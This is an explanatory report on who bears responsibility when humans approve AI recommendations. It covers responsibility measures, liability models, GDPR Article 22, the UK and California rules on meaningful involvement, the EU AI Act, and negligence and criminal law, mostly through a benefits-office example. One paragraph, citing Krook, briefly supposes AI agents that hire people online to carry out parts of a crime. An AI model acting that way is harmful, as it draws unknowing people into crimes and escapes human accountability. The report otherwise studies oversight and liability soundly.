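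The theoretical share is the share a perfectly rational inspector would have if they knew how good the machine was. The measured share comes from the students' actual choices. For the felt share, students rated three statements about how much they had relied on the machine, and Douer and Meyer converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard task with two strong machines. One was the strong machine from before, and the other was set so cautiously that it flagged nearly all the defective items but also 65% of the intact ones.

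| Student's task | Machine | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong but over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six rows, the correlation is 0.98 between the theoretical and measured shares and 0.94 between the measured and felt shares. The formula therefore predicts well which arrangements give people a larger share, but it predicts the size of that share less well. Students with the hard task and the strong machine had a theoretical share of 12% but contributed nearly four times as much, because they overrated their own judgment. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the machine,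 so an operator can gain a larger share by making worse decisions.

The students' felt share depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. Their ratings also measured felt contribution, which is not the same as feeling answerable. When Douer and Meyer asked how far the students agreed that a person aided by the machine remains responsible for the process, average agreement never fell below 4, the middle of the scale. Students with the hard task and the strong machine rated their own contribution at 2.5 but their agreement with that statement at 4.3. They seem to have thought a person can contribute little and still be responsible.

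The students learned at once whether each answer was right. A benefits officer may learn of an error only months later, on appeal, or never, and so has less chance to learn how far to trust the system. The formula also assumes that the operator behaves consistently. If the officer's attention fades during the afternoon, a single figure for the day will be inaccurate for both the morning and the afternoon, although the office could calculate a separate figure for each.

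### Judging one decision

An average over thousands of files is of little use in judging a single case, such as that of the family with the one-off payment. Douer and Meyer (2023) discuss this difficulty in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, using the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring a warning justifies a resignation depends partly on how many false alarms the systems had been producing.

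Douer and Meyer propose two measures for a single event. One concerns information. It compares the conclusion that the evidence as a whole supports with the conclusions that the machine's evidence and the person's own evidence would each support alone. Each conclusion is a set of probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the family is ineligible, and a standard formula gives the distance between any two sets. The person's share is

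distance from the machine-only conclusion / (distance from the machine-only conclusion + distance from the person-only conclusion)

If the officer's screen shows only the system's income figure, the conclusion comes entirely from the system and the officer's share is 0. If the officer's own reading of the file determines the conclusion and the system's figure doesn't change it, the share is 1. If the two sources separately support the same conclusion, the share is 0.5.

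The other measure asks how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It compares the expected benefit of the chosen action, U(chosen), with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

The best action scores 1. An action that is worse by one unit of benefit scores 0.37, and one worse by three units scores 0.05. The score depends heavily on what counts as one unit, so a court would have to agree on a scale before it could use the score.

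Reasonableness comes closer to blame than the other measures. The untrained officer, who has the bank letter but does not know the rule about lump sums, scores well for approving the refusal. An officer who knows the rule and has seen the letter scores badly. But the rushed officer who never reached page nine also scores well, because that officer did not know about the lump sum. To decide whether the officer should have read on, an investigator would have to score the earlier choice to stop reading, taking into account the penalty for falling behind.

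Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, assign responsibility for an error by asking what a human working alone would have done. They consider a system that decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a human. If the system wrongly decided a case without referring it, they hold the AI and the designers of the referral rule responsible, even if a human would have made the same mistake, because the system should have referred the case. If the system referred the case and a human working alone would also have got it wrong, they hold the human responsible.

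That last rule is hard to accept as an account of blame. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin call such errors "inevitable" because neither the human nor the machine could have avoided them. The untrained officer would become responsible for the income error as soon as the system marked the file for review, even though the mark would not have taught the officer the rule. Holding the AI responsible also conflicts with the view of Porter and colleagues that software can only be a cause.

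The same framework works better for the office's decision to install the system. It measures blameworthiness as the increase in the chance of error compared with using humans alone, discounted for cost savings. If officers alone get 3% of cases wrong and the new arrangement gets 4% wrong, the office's blameworthiness is at most one percentage point. If the new arrangement makes fewer errors, the office's blameworthiness is 0.

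### What the operator is able to change

An officer's share in a decision also depends on what the screen lets them do. Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to define the three arrangements that they illustrate with a route planner. They treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult while it runs. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The option to halt everything doesn't count, because it produces no result.

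In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. In an endpoint action, it makes exactly one, and the answer is the final output. In an involved interaction, it makes more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, and it keeps calculating between the driver's answers.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. A planner that asks the driver twenty yes-or-no questions looks like an involved interaction, but in principle it could list a route for every combination of answers and let the driver choose, which would be an endpoint action. No driver could use that list, because it would have 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million. The classification describes what an operator can change in principle, which may be far more than a person can manage. A driver may also have less influence than the questions suggest, because a planner could ask many and ignore the answers. Chiodo and colleagues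 warn that an outsider would find this hard to detect.

They favour involved interaction because every question put to the operator reveals something about what the machine is doing. The operator's answers divide one large black box into several smaller ones. If a benefits system had prompted the officer with "Was this deposit a one-off?", the officer would have seen how it was counting the family's income, and a truthful answer might have prevented the refusal.

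However, this makes responsibility harder to assign. If an officer only approves a refusal, the record contains one human act and its effect. If the officer answered twelve questions and the system then refused the claim, the cause might be one answer, a combination of several, or something the machine did between them. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

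They call the trade-off "unavoidable", which seems too strong because they argue for it informally rather than deriving it from their definitions. An office that keeps a log could rerun the case twelve times, changing one answer each time. This works if the questions stay the same. If a changed answer leads the system to ask new questions, nobody knows how the officer would have answered them, so the difficulty remains.

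The simpler arrangements also make responsibility look clearer than it is. A log of approvals records who approved a decision but not whether that person could have known better. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making the operator a scapegoat. For cases where nobody can trace the cause, they cite British asbestos litigation, in which courts made employers pay in proportion to a worker's exposure without proof of whose fibres had caused the disease.

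### Whether liability makes operators check

Making people pay for harm can also change how carefully they act next time. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this effect for an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who uses AI advice.

In one model, an expert chooses between a safe course and a risky one. The risky course is worth V to the expert, but with probability q it causes somebody else harm H, which is larger than V. If harm occurs, the expert suffers a reputational loss d. Before choosing, the expert can buy advice from an AI system. With probability p the advice is sound and correct. Otherwise it is a hallucination, which is right half the time by luck. The expert can check the advice at a cost of k, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise p above a publicly known baseline,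 but nobody else can see how much it has spent.

De Chiara and colleagues compare two rules. Under operator liability, the expert pays for the harm. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the expert followed the system's advice to take the risky course. They concentrate on activities so dangerous that nobody should undertake them without good advice. For these, an expert who is liable will consider checking only if

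m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V[q(H + d) − V])

Under this condition, a check must be effective enough to justify its cost. This resembles the Learned Hand formula in negligence law, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it is expected to prevent. Under developer liability, H drops out of the condition and only the expert's reputation remains, so checking is harder to justify.

One of the paper's illustrations sets V at 4, H at 20, d at 4, q at 0.3, m at 0.8 and k at 0.2. The left side of the condition is then 4 and the right side about 0.56, so checking can be worthwhile. Under the paper's other formulas, these values imply that a liable expert ignores the system if p is below 0.14. If p is between 0.14 and 0.89, the expert checks any advice to take the risky course. Above 0.89, the expert follows the advice unchecked, because hallucinations are too rare to be worth looking for. If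 the developer is liable instead, this expert never checks.

However, a serious drawback of operator liability is that it gives the developer no reason to improve the system, because the developer does not pay for harm and buyers cannot see how accurate the system is. Developer liability supplies that reason but distorts the expert's choices. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it induces the expert to check the system, the checks are worth their cost, and the system's baseline accuracy is in the middle range. In their illustration, operator liability does better until the baseline reaches about 0.65, after which the gain from a more accurate system outweighs the loss of checking.

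The two safeguards can also undermine each other. If experts become better at spotting hallucinations, a liable developer may spend less on accuracy because it expects the experts to catch more errors.

Several changes to the assumptions would alter the result:

- If buyers could see the system's accuracy, perhaps through independent tests, they would pay more for a better one. Operator liability would then give the best outcome by itself.
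- If the activity were safe enough to undertake without advice, developer liability would always be better.
- If courts could confirm that a check had taken place, the law could excuse only those operators who had checked. That would leave operator liability as the best rule in fewer cases.
- If the operator or the developer could not afford the damages, the best rule would change. The model assumes that both can pay in full.

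The last assumption fits an employee poorly, as does the assumption that the operator profits from the risky course, decides whether to buy the system and chooses how much to spend on checking. The benefits office does all of these things itself, so the model's "operator" resembles the deployer more than the person at the screen.

Suppose an untrained officer would spot only one hallucination in ten, so that m is 0.1. With the illustration's other values unchanged, the left side of the condition for checking falls to 0.5, below the required 0.56. If a trained officer can spot 80% of hallucinations, but the penalty for missing the daily target raises the cost of a check, k, from 0.2 to 1.5, the left side is 0.53, which is also too low. The threat of liability would not make either officer check, but the office could raise m by providing training and lower k by relaxing the target. The model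 judges rules by total profit after compensation, so it does not assess whether it is fair to make a particular person pay.

### Penalties as proof of real oversight

A client who buys AI-assisted work can see that a firm has assigned someone to oversee the system but not whether that person could catch an error. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) considers a contractual remedy in which the firm promises to pay a penalty if its work fails. The promise is meant to distinguish firms that keep capable staff from firms that only claim to. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, asks how large a penalty courts must be willing to enforce for this to work.

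Suppose the work is worth v and the client could prove a failure with probability θ. The penalty must be at least v/θ, because the client will collect it only when the failure can be proved. It must also be no more than the firm can afford and no more than courts will enforce. If M is the lower of these two limits, as a multiple of v, the promise can work only if

θ ≥ 1/M

If clients can prove 85% of failures, the penalty must be at least 1.18 times the value of the work. Failures are harder to prove if the tool that checks the work uses the same underlying model as the AI that produced it, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. If this halves the share of failures clients can prove, the penalty must be at least 2.35 times the value. Courts that enforce only compensation for the actual loss limit the penalty to the value of the work, so a promise can work only if clients can prove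 every failure.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have been able to enforce a penalty larger than the loss, provided it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that this interest could be maintaining real human oversight. But firms will maintain oversight only if clients pay for it, and clients will pay only if they expect courts to enforce large enough penalties. The enforceable penalty could therefore settle at either of two levels. With Bauer's figures for England, these are the actual loss and four times the loss, and the tipping point between them is 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough, and firms could no longer afford penalties of 1.77 times the loss, the enforceable penalty would fall to the actual loss and probably stay there even after the insurers came back.

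A proof checker has verified the core of the mathematics, so the doubts concern the assumptions. Bauer assumes that a court enforces either the largest penalty the law permits or only compensation, and that it protects oversight only where promises of this kind would work. If courts enforced each recognised clause only at the level the market already expected, the tipping point would disappear. The figures for England come from legal sources and an earlier model, not from data on contracts. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest in this sense. Firms could also limit the damage by drafting the payment as something other than a penalty.

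In this model, the penalty falls on the firm, which hires and trains the operators and sets their workload. If the firm could pass the penalty on to the operators through their employment contracts, it would lose nothing by neglecting their training, and the client could not tell from the firm's promise whether the operators could catch an error.

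## What statutes and courts require of the person who approves

Statutes that require a human reviewer mostly put the duty, and any fine, on the organisation. They also set out when a person's part in a decision is real enough to count. Older and more general law, such as negligence and criminal law, determines whether an officer must pay compensation or face punishment after a wrong refusal. These questions are separate, so one court could find that an officer's review was too superficial to count as human involvement, and another could find the officer negligent for not reviewing the case properly.

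### When a reviewer counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions about people since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a statute authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. All three cases require safeguards. In contract and consent cases, people must at least have the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result.

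A refusal of benefits has legal effects, so Article 22 applies to the benefits office unless a human takes part in the decision. If clicking "approve" counts as taking part, the office can avoid Article 22 with little work. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of the day's 60 refusals finishes in 20 minutes, and the office then needs neither a statute nor safeguards under Article 22. The family with the one-off payment is worse off than if the office had employed no officer, because nobody has looked at its case and it has lost its right under Article 22 to have a human do so.

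Courts do not have to accept a person's approval as proof of real human review. When drivers challenged Uber's automated decisions about them, the company replied that its staff had reviewed those decisions, and a lower court in Amsterdam agreed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023 and found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is from Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the ruling similarly.

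The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed such decisions first. A company that followed only that advice could hire the sort of reviewer that the Amsterdam judges had dismissed as symbolic.

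Another way round Article 22 is to let one company calculate a score and another act on it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

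The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

Under this reasoning, the reviewer's influence matters more than the reviewer's presence. But the case involved two separate companies, so a benefits office that runs its own software can argue that its case is different. The Court also set no figure for how often a lender must follow the score for it to apply. Any such figure would have the same weakness as the entropy measure of an operator's share, which does not distinguish careful agreement from blind approval.

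### The British and Californian definitions

British law now requires human involvement in a decision to be meaningful. Under Article 22A of the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought this test into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

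*Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test. A person must have real influence before the decision takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Passing on the system's result is not enough, and neither is helping to design the system, since that happens long before anyone applies. The principle predates the statute, as the ICO was already telling organisations in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation.

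The ICO reviewed employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found that most employers believed a human was making the decisions, though hiring managers often paid little attention to low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, a tool marks each application red, amber or green, and a manager has been trained to review them all. The manager studies the green ones, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The decisions on the red candidates are solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button. Similarly, a rushed benefits officer who reads some refusals and approves others without reading them would be meaningfully involved only in the ones they read, and the rest would be solely automated.

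Britain has also changed the rules for decisions in which the human's involvement does not count. An organisation may now fully automate a significant decision, except in some restricted cases, such as those involving health data or other sensitive information. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the result. A British organisation can still use a nominal reviewer to avoid these safeguards, but it has less to gain than an organisation under the EU rule, for which a nominal reviewer may be the only way around a ban.

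Admitting that refusals are automatic could help applicants. If six of the day's 60 families contested the result, an officer could spend an hour on each case. Families who did not know that they could object, or were too tired to, would get no review. The ICO leaves the choice to employers, who must either involve a human meaningfully in every candidate's case or provide the safeguards. Its detailed advice is not final. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft in March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming in November.

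California's privacy regulator has written a more exact definition into its regulations on automated decision-making technology. A human is involved only if that person

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations apply to businesses and not to public agencies, so they would not cover the untrained officer or the rushed officer. If they did, the untrained officer would fail the first requirement, and the rushed officer would fail the second for every file left unread. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs or healthcare have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Their duties include giving notice and, with some exceptions, letting people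 opt out. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. The regulator dropped that part, so a business with a qualified reviewer does not have these duties even if the software does most of the work.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act avoids the problem of the nominal reviewer differently, because its oversight duties still apply when a person makes the final decision. Those duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The duties would therefore cover the benefits office.

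Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

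These rules do not make it an offence for an officer to give in to automation bias. The duties belong to the developer and the deployer, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies. Unlike this report, the Act uses "operator" for companies such as developers, deployers and importers. But a self-employed doctor or lawyer who uses a high-risk system at work may be both the deployer and the person at the screen.

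An office with an untrained officer would clearly breach Article 26. The rushed officer's situation is less clear, because that officer has competence, training and formal authority, and neither article sets a minimum time per case. The family's lawyer would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, or that the officer lacks real authority if the office penalises slowness. Both arguments seem good, but no court has settled them yet.

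Companies can easily document an overseer's training, but as Bauer points out, regulators are no better placed than clients to judge the overseer's real ability. The Act also leaves the choice of overseer to the company. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained who the overseer should be or how to enforce the rule, but this overstates the problem, given Article 26 and the fines.

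These duties do not bind anyone yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, including benefits, jobs and credit. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission says in draft guidelines, which Bauer describes, that a system still counts as high-risk if its human reviewer has no real power to change the outcome.

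### Negligence and the rushed officer

Suppose the family wants compensation from the officer personally. In a negligence claim, it must normally show that the officer owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused a kind of loss the law recognises. In England the claim would probably fail on the duty of care. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, the Court of Appeal held that an official deciding a claim for unemployment benefit owed the claimant no such duty, because the proper remedy was a statutory appeal. Doctors have no such protection against negligence claims by their patients, so the rest of the analysis assumes that a duty exists.

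Many American courts judge reasonableness with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution would prevent only some of the harm, P should be the reduction in probability that it brings about.

Suppose that one refusal in fifty is wrong and that a wrong refusal costs a family €1,500 before an appeal corrects it. Suppose also that an officer who spends five more minutes on each file would catch half of the errors. This would reduce the probability of harm by 1/100, so P × L is €15 per refusal. At €30 an hour, the officer's five minutes cost the office €2.50. For all 60 refusals, the extra time would cost €150 a day and prevent €900 of losses on average. On these figures, the office is negligent if it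 leaves officers no time to read the files.

The calculation is different for the officer. Spending five minutes uses up the time allowed for two other files, so the officer misses the day's target and loses, say, a €40 bonus.

| Precaution | Cost falls on | B | P × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five more minutes on a refusal | The office, in wages | €2.50 | €15 |
| Five more minutes on a refusal | The rushed officer, in lost bonus | €40 | €15 |
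| Five more minutes by an officer who does not know the rules | The office, in wages | €2.50 | Close to 0 |
| One day's training for that officer | The office, in wages | €240, once | €15 for each refusal then read properly |

If the lost bonus counts as part of the burden, the officer acted reasonably by not reading on. An economist would object that the bonus is only a transfer, since the office keeps what the officer loses, and that the true cost of reading is still €2.50. Counting the bonus would also let an employer excuse its staff's carelessness by penalising care. But leaving it out means judging the officer by a cost other than the one the officer faced. The common law mostly leaves it out, because an employer's orders are generally no defence to an employee's own negligence, though a moral judgment can give the lost bonus more weight.

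Law and morality also differ over the untrained officer. Extra reading by someone who does not recognise the error prevents almost nothing, so skipping it was not negligent under the formula. Training would pay for itself after about 20 refusals. But English courts do not lower the standard for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), it similarly required a junior hospital doctor to show the skill that the post called for. It cleared the doctor because he had asked a senior colleague to check the work. An officer who doesn't know the benefit rules could likewise be negligent for deciding alone, and could avoid this by asking for help.

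### The organisation's share of the bill

An officer's approval of an AI recommendation does not necessarily protect the organisation from a claim for its own negligence. In Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), the injury lawyer Rick Wagner distinguishes tools that assist a decision from tools that in practice replace it. Replacement comes about through heavy workloads, performance targets or a requirement to justify in writing any departure from the recommendation, and rarely through a written policy. If such pressure makes careless approval foreseeable, that carelessness usually does not break the chain of causation between the organisation's conduct and the harm.

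Wagner's precedent is Colossus, a program that American insurers adopted in the 1990s to value injury claims. The insurers called it advisory and stressed that their claims staff could depart from its figures. Litigants and regulators examined how much freedom the staff had in practice, and Allstate settled with regulators in several states over its use of the program. Wagner has spent a career in personal injury litigation, and the article reads like the argument of a claimant's lawyer. Still, its view of causation is orthodox, and under that view the office's target is evidence against the office.

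Under vicarious liability, even a careful office may have to pay for an officer's wrong if it occurred in the course of the job. The family then needs to prove only the officer's negligence, and it can collect from a defendant with money. The officer remains liable too. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover from a lorry driver the damages it had paid for his carelessness. British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims in ordinary cases. California's Labor Code goes further and requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs, so an office there would find it hard to make an officer pay for an honest mistake.

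To escape Article 22, the office has to show that the officer exercised real judgment. The better its evidence for this, the easier it becomes for the family to prove that the officer exercised that judgment badly, and the office will probably have to pay for that too.

### Professionals and criminal charges

Doctors, lawyers and engineers are more exposed to personal liability than clerks because they hold licences in their own names, often carry their own insurance, and sell their judgment. English courts generally accept that a doctor was careful if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the same conduct. That test could become too lenient as AI spreads. If most radiologists came to approve a program's reports after half a minute, a hurried radiologist could cite common practice as a defence. But in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of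 Lords held that a judge may reject a common practice that does not stand up to logical analysis.

The professional can also be faulted for either following or rejecting an AI's recommendation. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may have failed to think independently, while one who rejects a right recommendation may have ignored useful evidence. Htin describes the same predicament among social workers who use predictive tools. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. In principle, neither outcome is enough for liability, which depends on whether the professional used reasonable care with the information available at the time.

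Criminal law normally requires more than a mistake. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and unreasonably take it. Some legal systems also punish gross negligence, especially when somebody dies, even if the person never noticed the risk. The defendant in *R v Adomako* (1994) was in a position close to that of someone supervising a machine. He was an anaesthetist who failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction for manslaughter. The jury had to decide whether his conduct was so bad, in all the circumstances, that it amounted to a crime. An impossible workload set by an employer would be one of those circumstances. Prosecutors in Arizona similarly charged the safety driver, not Uber, after one of the company's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

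People who unknowingly help to commit somebody else's crime have a stronger defence. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime. Under the principle of innocent agency, a hired person's liability is likely to depend on what they knew. A courier who delivers a sealed parcel would not be guilty just because the contents were stolen. By analogy, an operator who approves one harmless-looking step of an unlawful plan should not be liable either, unless they knew what the plan was. Krook would narrow this protection by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That rule would be severe for an operator under pressure, because almost everybody now knows that AI systems make mistakes.

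### Claims against the developer

A victim may do better by suing the company that built the system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so its manufacturer is liable if a defect causes harm, even if the manufacturer was not careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

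If a defective program and an inattentive radiologist together miss a tumour, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient under the directive. National law may still allow the developer to recover part of the money from the radiologist or the hospital. The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose required evidence, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A system that nobody could oversee effectively might therefore count against its developer once Article 14 of the AI Act applies.

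Htin describes a further presumption that applies when a system is so complex that proving how it caused the harm would be excessively difficult for the victim. The victim must still show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the developer can rebut the presumption.

The directive would do little for the family with the one-off payment. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Many decisions that organisations now hand to AI, such as those about jobs, loans and benefits, cause harm of these last two kinds.

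A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims, including claims over violations of fundamental rights. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. But the Commission's draft did not cover harm from a human decision in which the AI had only given advice. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace such harm to a human without special help. Adding an officer would therefore have deprived the family of the new rules on proof and left the officer as the obvious person to sue.

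In *AI Liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila criticised this treatment of mixed decisions and proposed covering all of them, whatever the human's intended role. The Commission withdrew its whole proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that there is no successor. Victims who cannot use the product rules must rely on each country's ordinary law of fault.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. A developer can therefore still argue that the person who approved the AI's output was at fault.

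### Immunity in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach to the "user-in-charge", who sits where a driver would but does not drive while the car's self-driving feature is on. Section 47 protects this person from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car behaves and faces regulatory penalties if it falls short. Crash victims can claim from the car's insurer under a separate 2018 Act without having to prove that anybody drove carelessly.

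Despite the immunity, the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car, and must be fit to drive. The immunity also ends if the car signals the person to take over and the transition period runs out. The law requires that period to be long enough for the person to prepare, but someone who has been reading a book may still become responsible for driving on a difficult road at short notice. To reduce this danger, the car needs a safe way to cope if nobody responds.

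The immunity is reasonable because a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. People who use ordinary driver assistance are still supposed to keep watching, and they get no immunity. The Act therefore removes the duty to supervise, and the liability that goes with it, only when the vehicle doesn't need supervision.

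A benefits office could give its officers the same immunity only if somebody certified that its software was safe to run unsupervised. Michigan's MIDAS would have fallen far short of that standard, because nearly all the fraud findings it made without human review were wrong. If an office needs its officers to catch errors, the same reasoning cannot justify making them immune, but it supports an argument against blaming them for errors they had no means of catching.

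Britain has not yet implemented most of its scheme. The Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, with pilots of some passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no user-in-charge has yet had to rely on the immunity.

### Whether operators should stay liable

Keeping the person who approves liable has practical advantages. Operators are often the last people who can stop an error, and some will check more carefully if they could lose money or a licence over a mistake. The victim also knows whom to sue. A family whose application is refused may never discover which company supplied the income data or who set the threshold for refusal, but the name of the officer who approved the decision could be at the bottom of the letter. Personal liability also gives professionals a reason to refuse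 an unsafe workload. A radiologist who says "I could lose my licence over this" has an argument that a hospital manager must take seriously.

These reasons are weaker for an employed clerk. Liability encourages checking only if the clerk can check, and the economic model of AI advice described earlier suggests that poor training or a demanding target can remove the incentive to check. The clerk probably cannot pay €1,500 to every family. Vicarious liability already lets victims sue the employer, an identifiable defendant that can pay.

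Botero Arcila argues that holding the human in the loop liable when they had little control defeats both main purposes of liability law. It gives no incentive to the party best placed to prevent the harm, and it makes the human in the loop compensate the victim for a loss they largely didn't cause. American scholars have found that courts tend to hold such people liable anyway. An expert group convened by the European Commission reached a similar conclusion about European law, which tends to treat the person at the front of a system as fully in control of it. These are lawyers' readings of rules and cases, so they don't show how often people with little control are held liable.

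Htin's more radical objection is that a regulator who requires a task no human can reliably perform has in effect required a breach of duty. Suppose a hospital buys software because it finds tumours that doctors cannot see, and then has a doctor verify each result. The doctor could not do this with any amount of effort, so the burden of precaution (B in the Hand formula) approaches infinity.

Yet if the burden is infinite, B is larger than P × L and the doctor should be found not negligent, as Htin acknowledges some would argue. The doctor would be held liable only if a statute demanded success instead of reasonable effort, or if a court inferred carelessness from the accident itself. The AI Act's oversight articles do not require individual overseers to succeed. Hindsight is the more serious danger. Htin thinks it is worse with AI than with ordinary machines, because nobody may be able to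 reconstruct the failure and show what a careful person would have noticed. That seems right for a neural network that misreads one scan in thousands, but less so for the benefits system, which miscounts every lump sum in the same way, so an expert could quickly reproduce the error.

Htin would specify the duties of the organisations that develop and deploy AI systems. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned a person to oversee a system without designing the work around human limits and training the person on how the system fails. A developer whose system caused an unexplained harm would be presumed negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This places liability on the parties that can prevent errors most cheaply, since building an interpretable system once costs less than having thousands of customers try to understand an opaque one.

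The weakness is in the proof, because some of the standards Htin would accept, including the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, describe a process for managing risk and do not set a maximum error rate. A developer could complete all the documents and still sell a system that miscounts income. Courts that treated those documents as sufficient would be accepting paperwork alone, much as they would accept a mere click under a loose reading of Article 22. They could avoid this by also asking for results, such as how many deliberately planted errors the office's own officers caught in the time they were given.

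## Experiments on whether operators catch AI errors

Researchers test operators, mostly doctors, by giving them advice from a real or simulated AI system, making sure that some of it is wrong, and recording how often they follow the wrong advice. Relying too much on a machine, known as automation bias, can produce two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a bad refusal. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. The experiments measure how well people catch errors, which is only one factor in whether they deserve blame for missing one.

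### Doctors and a failing AI system

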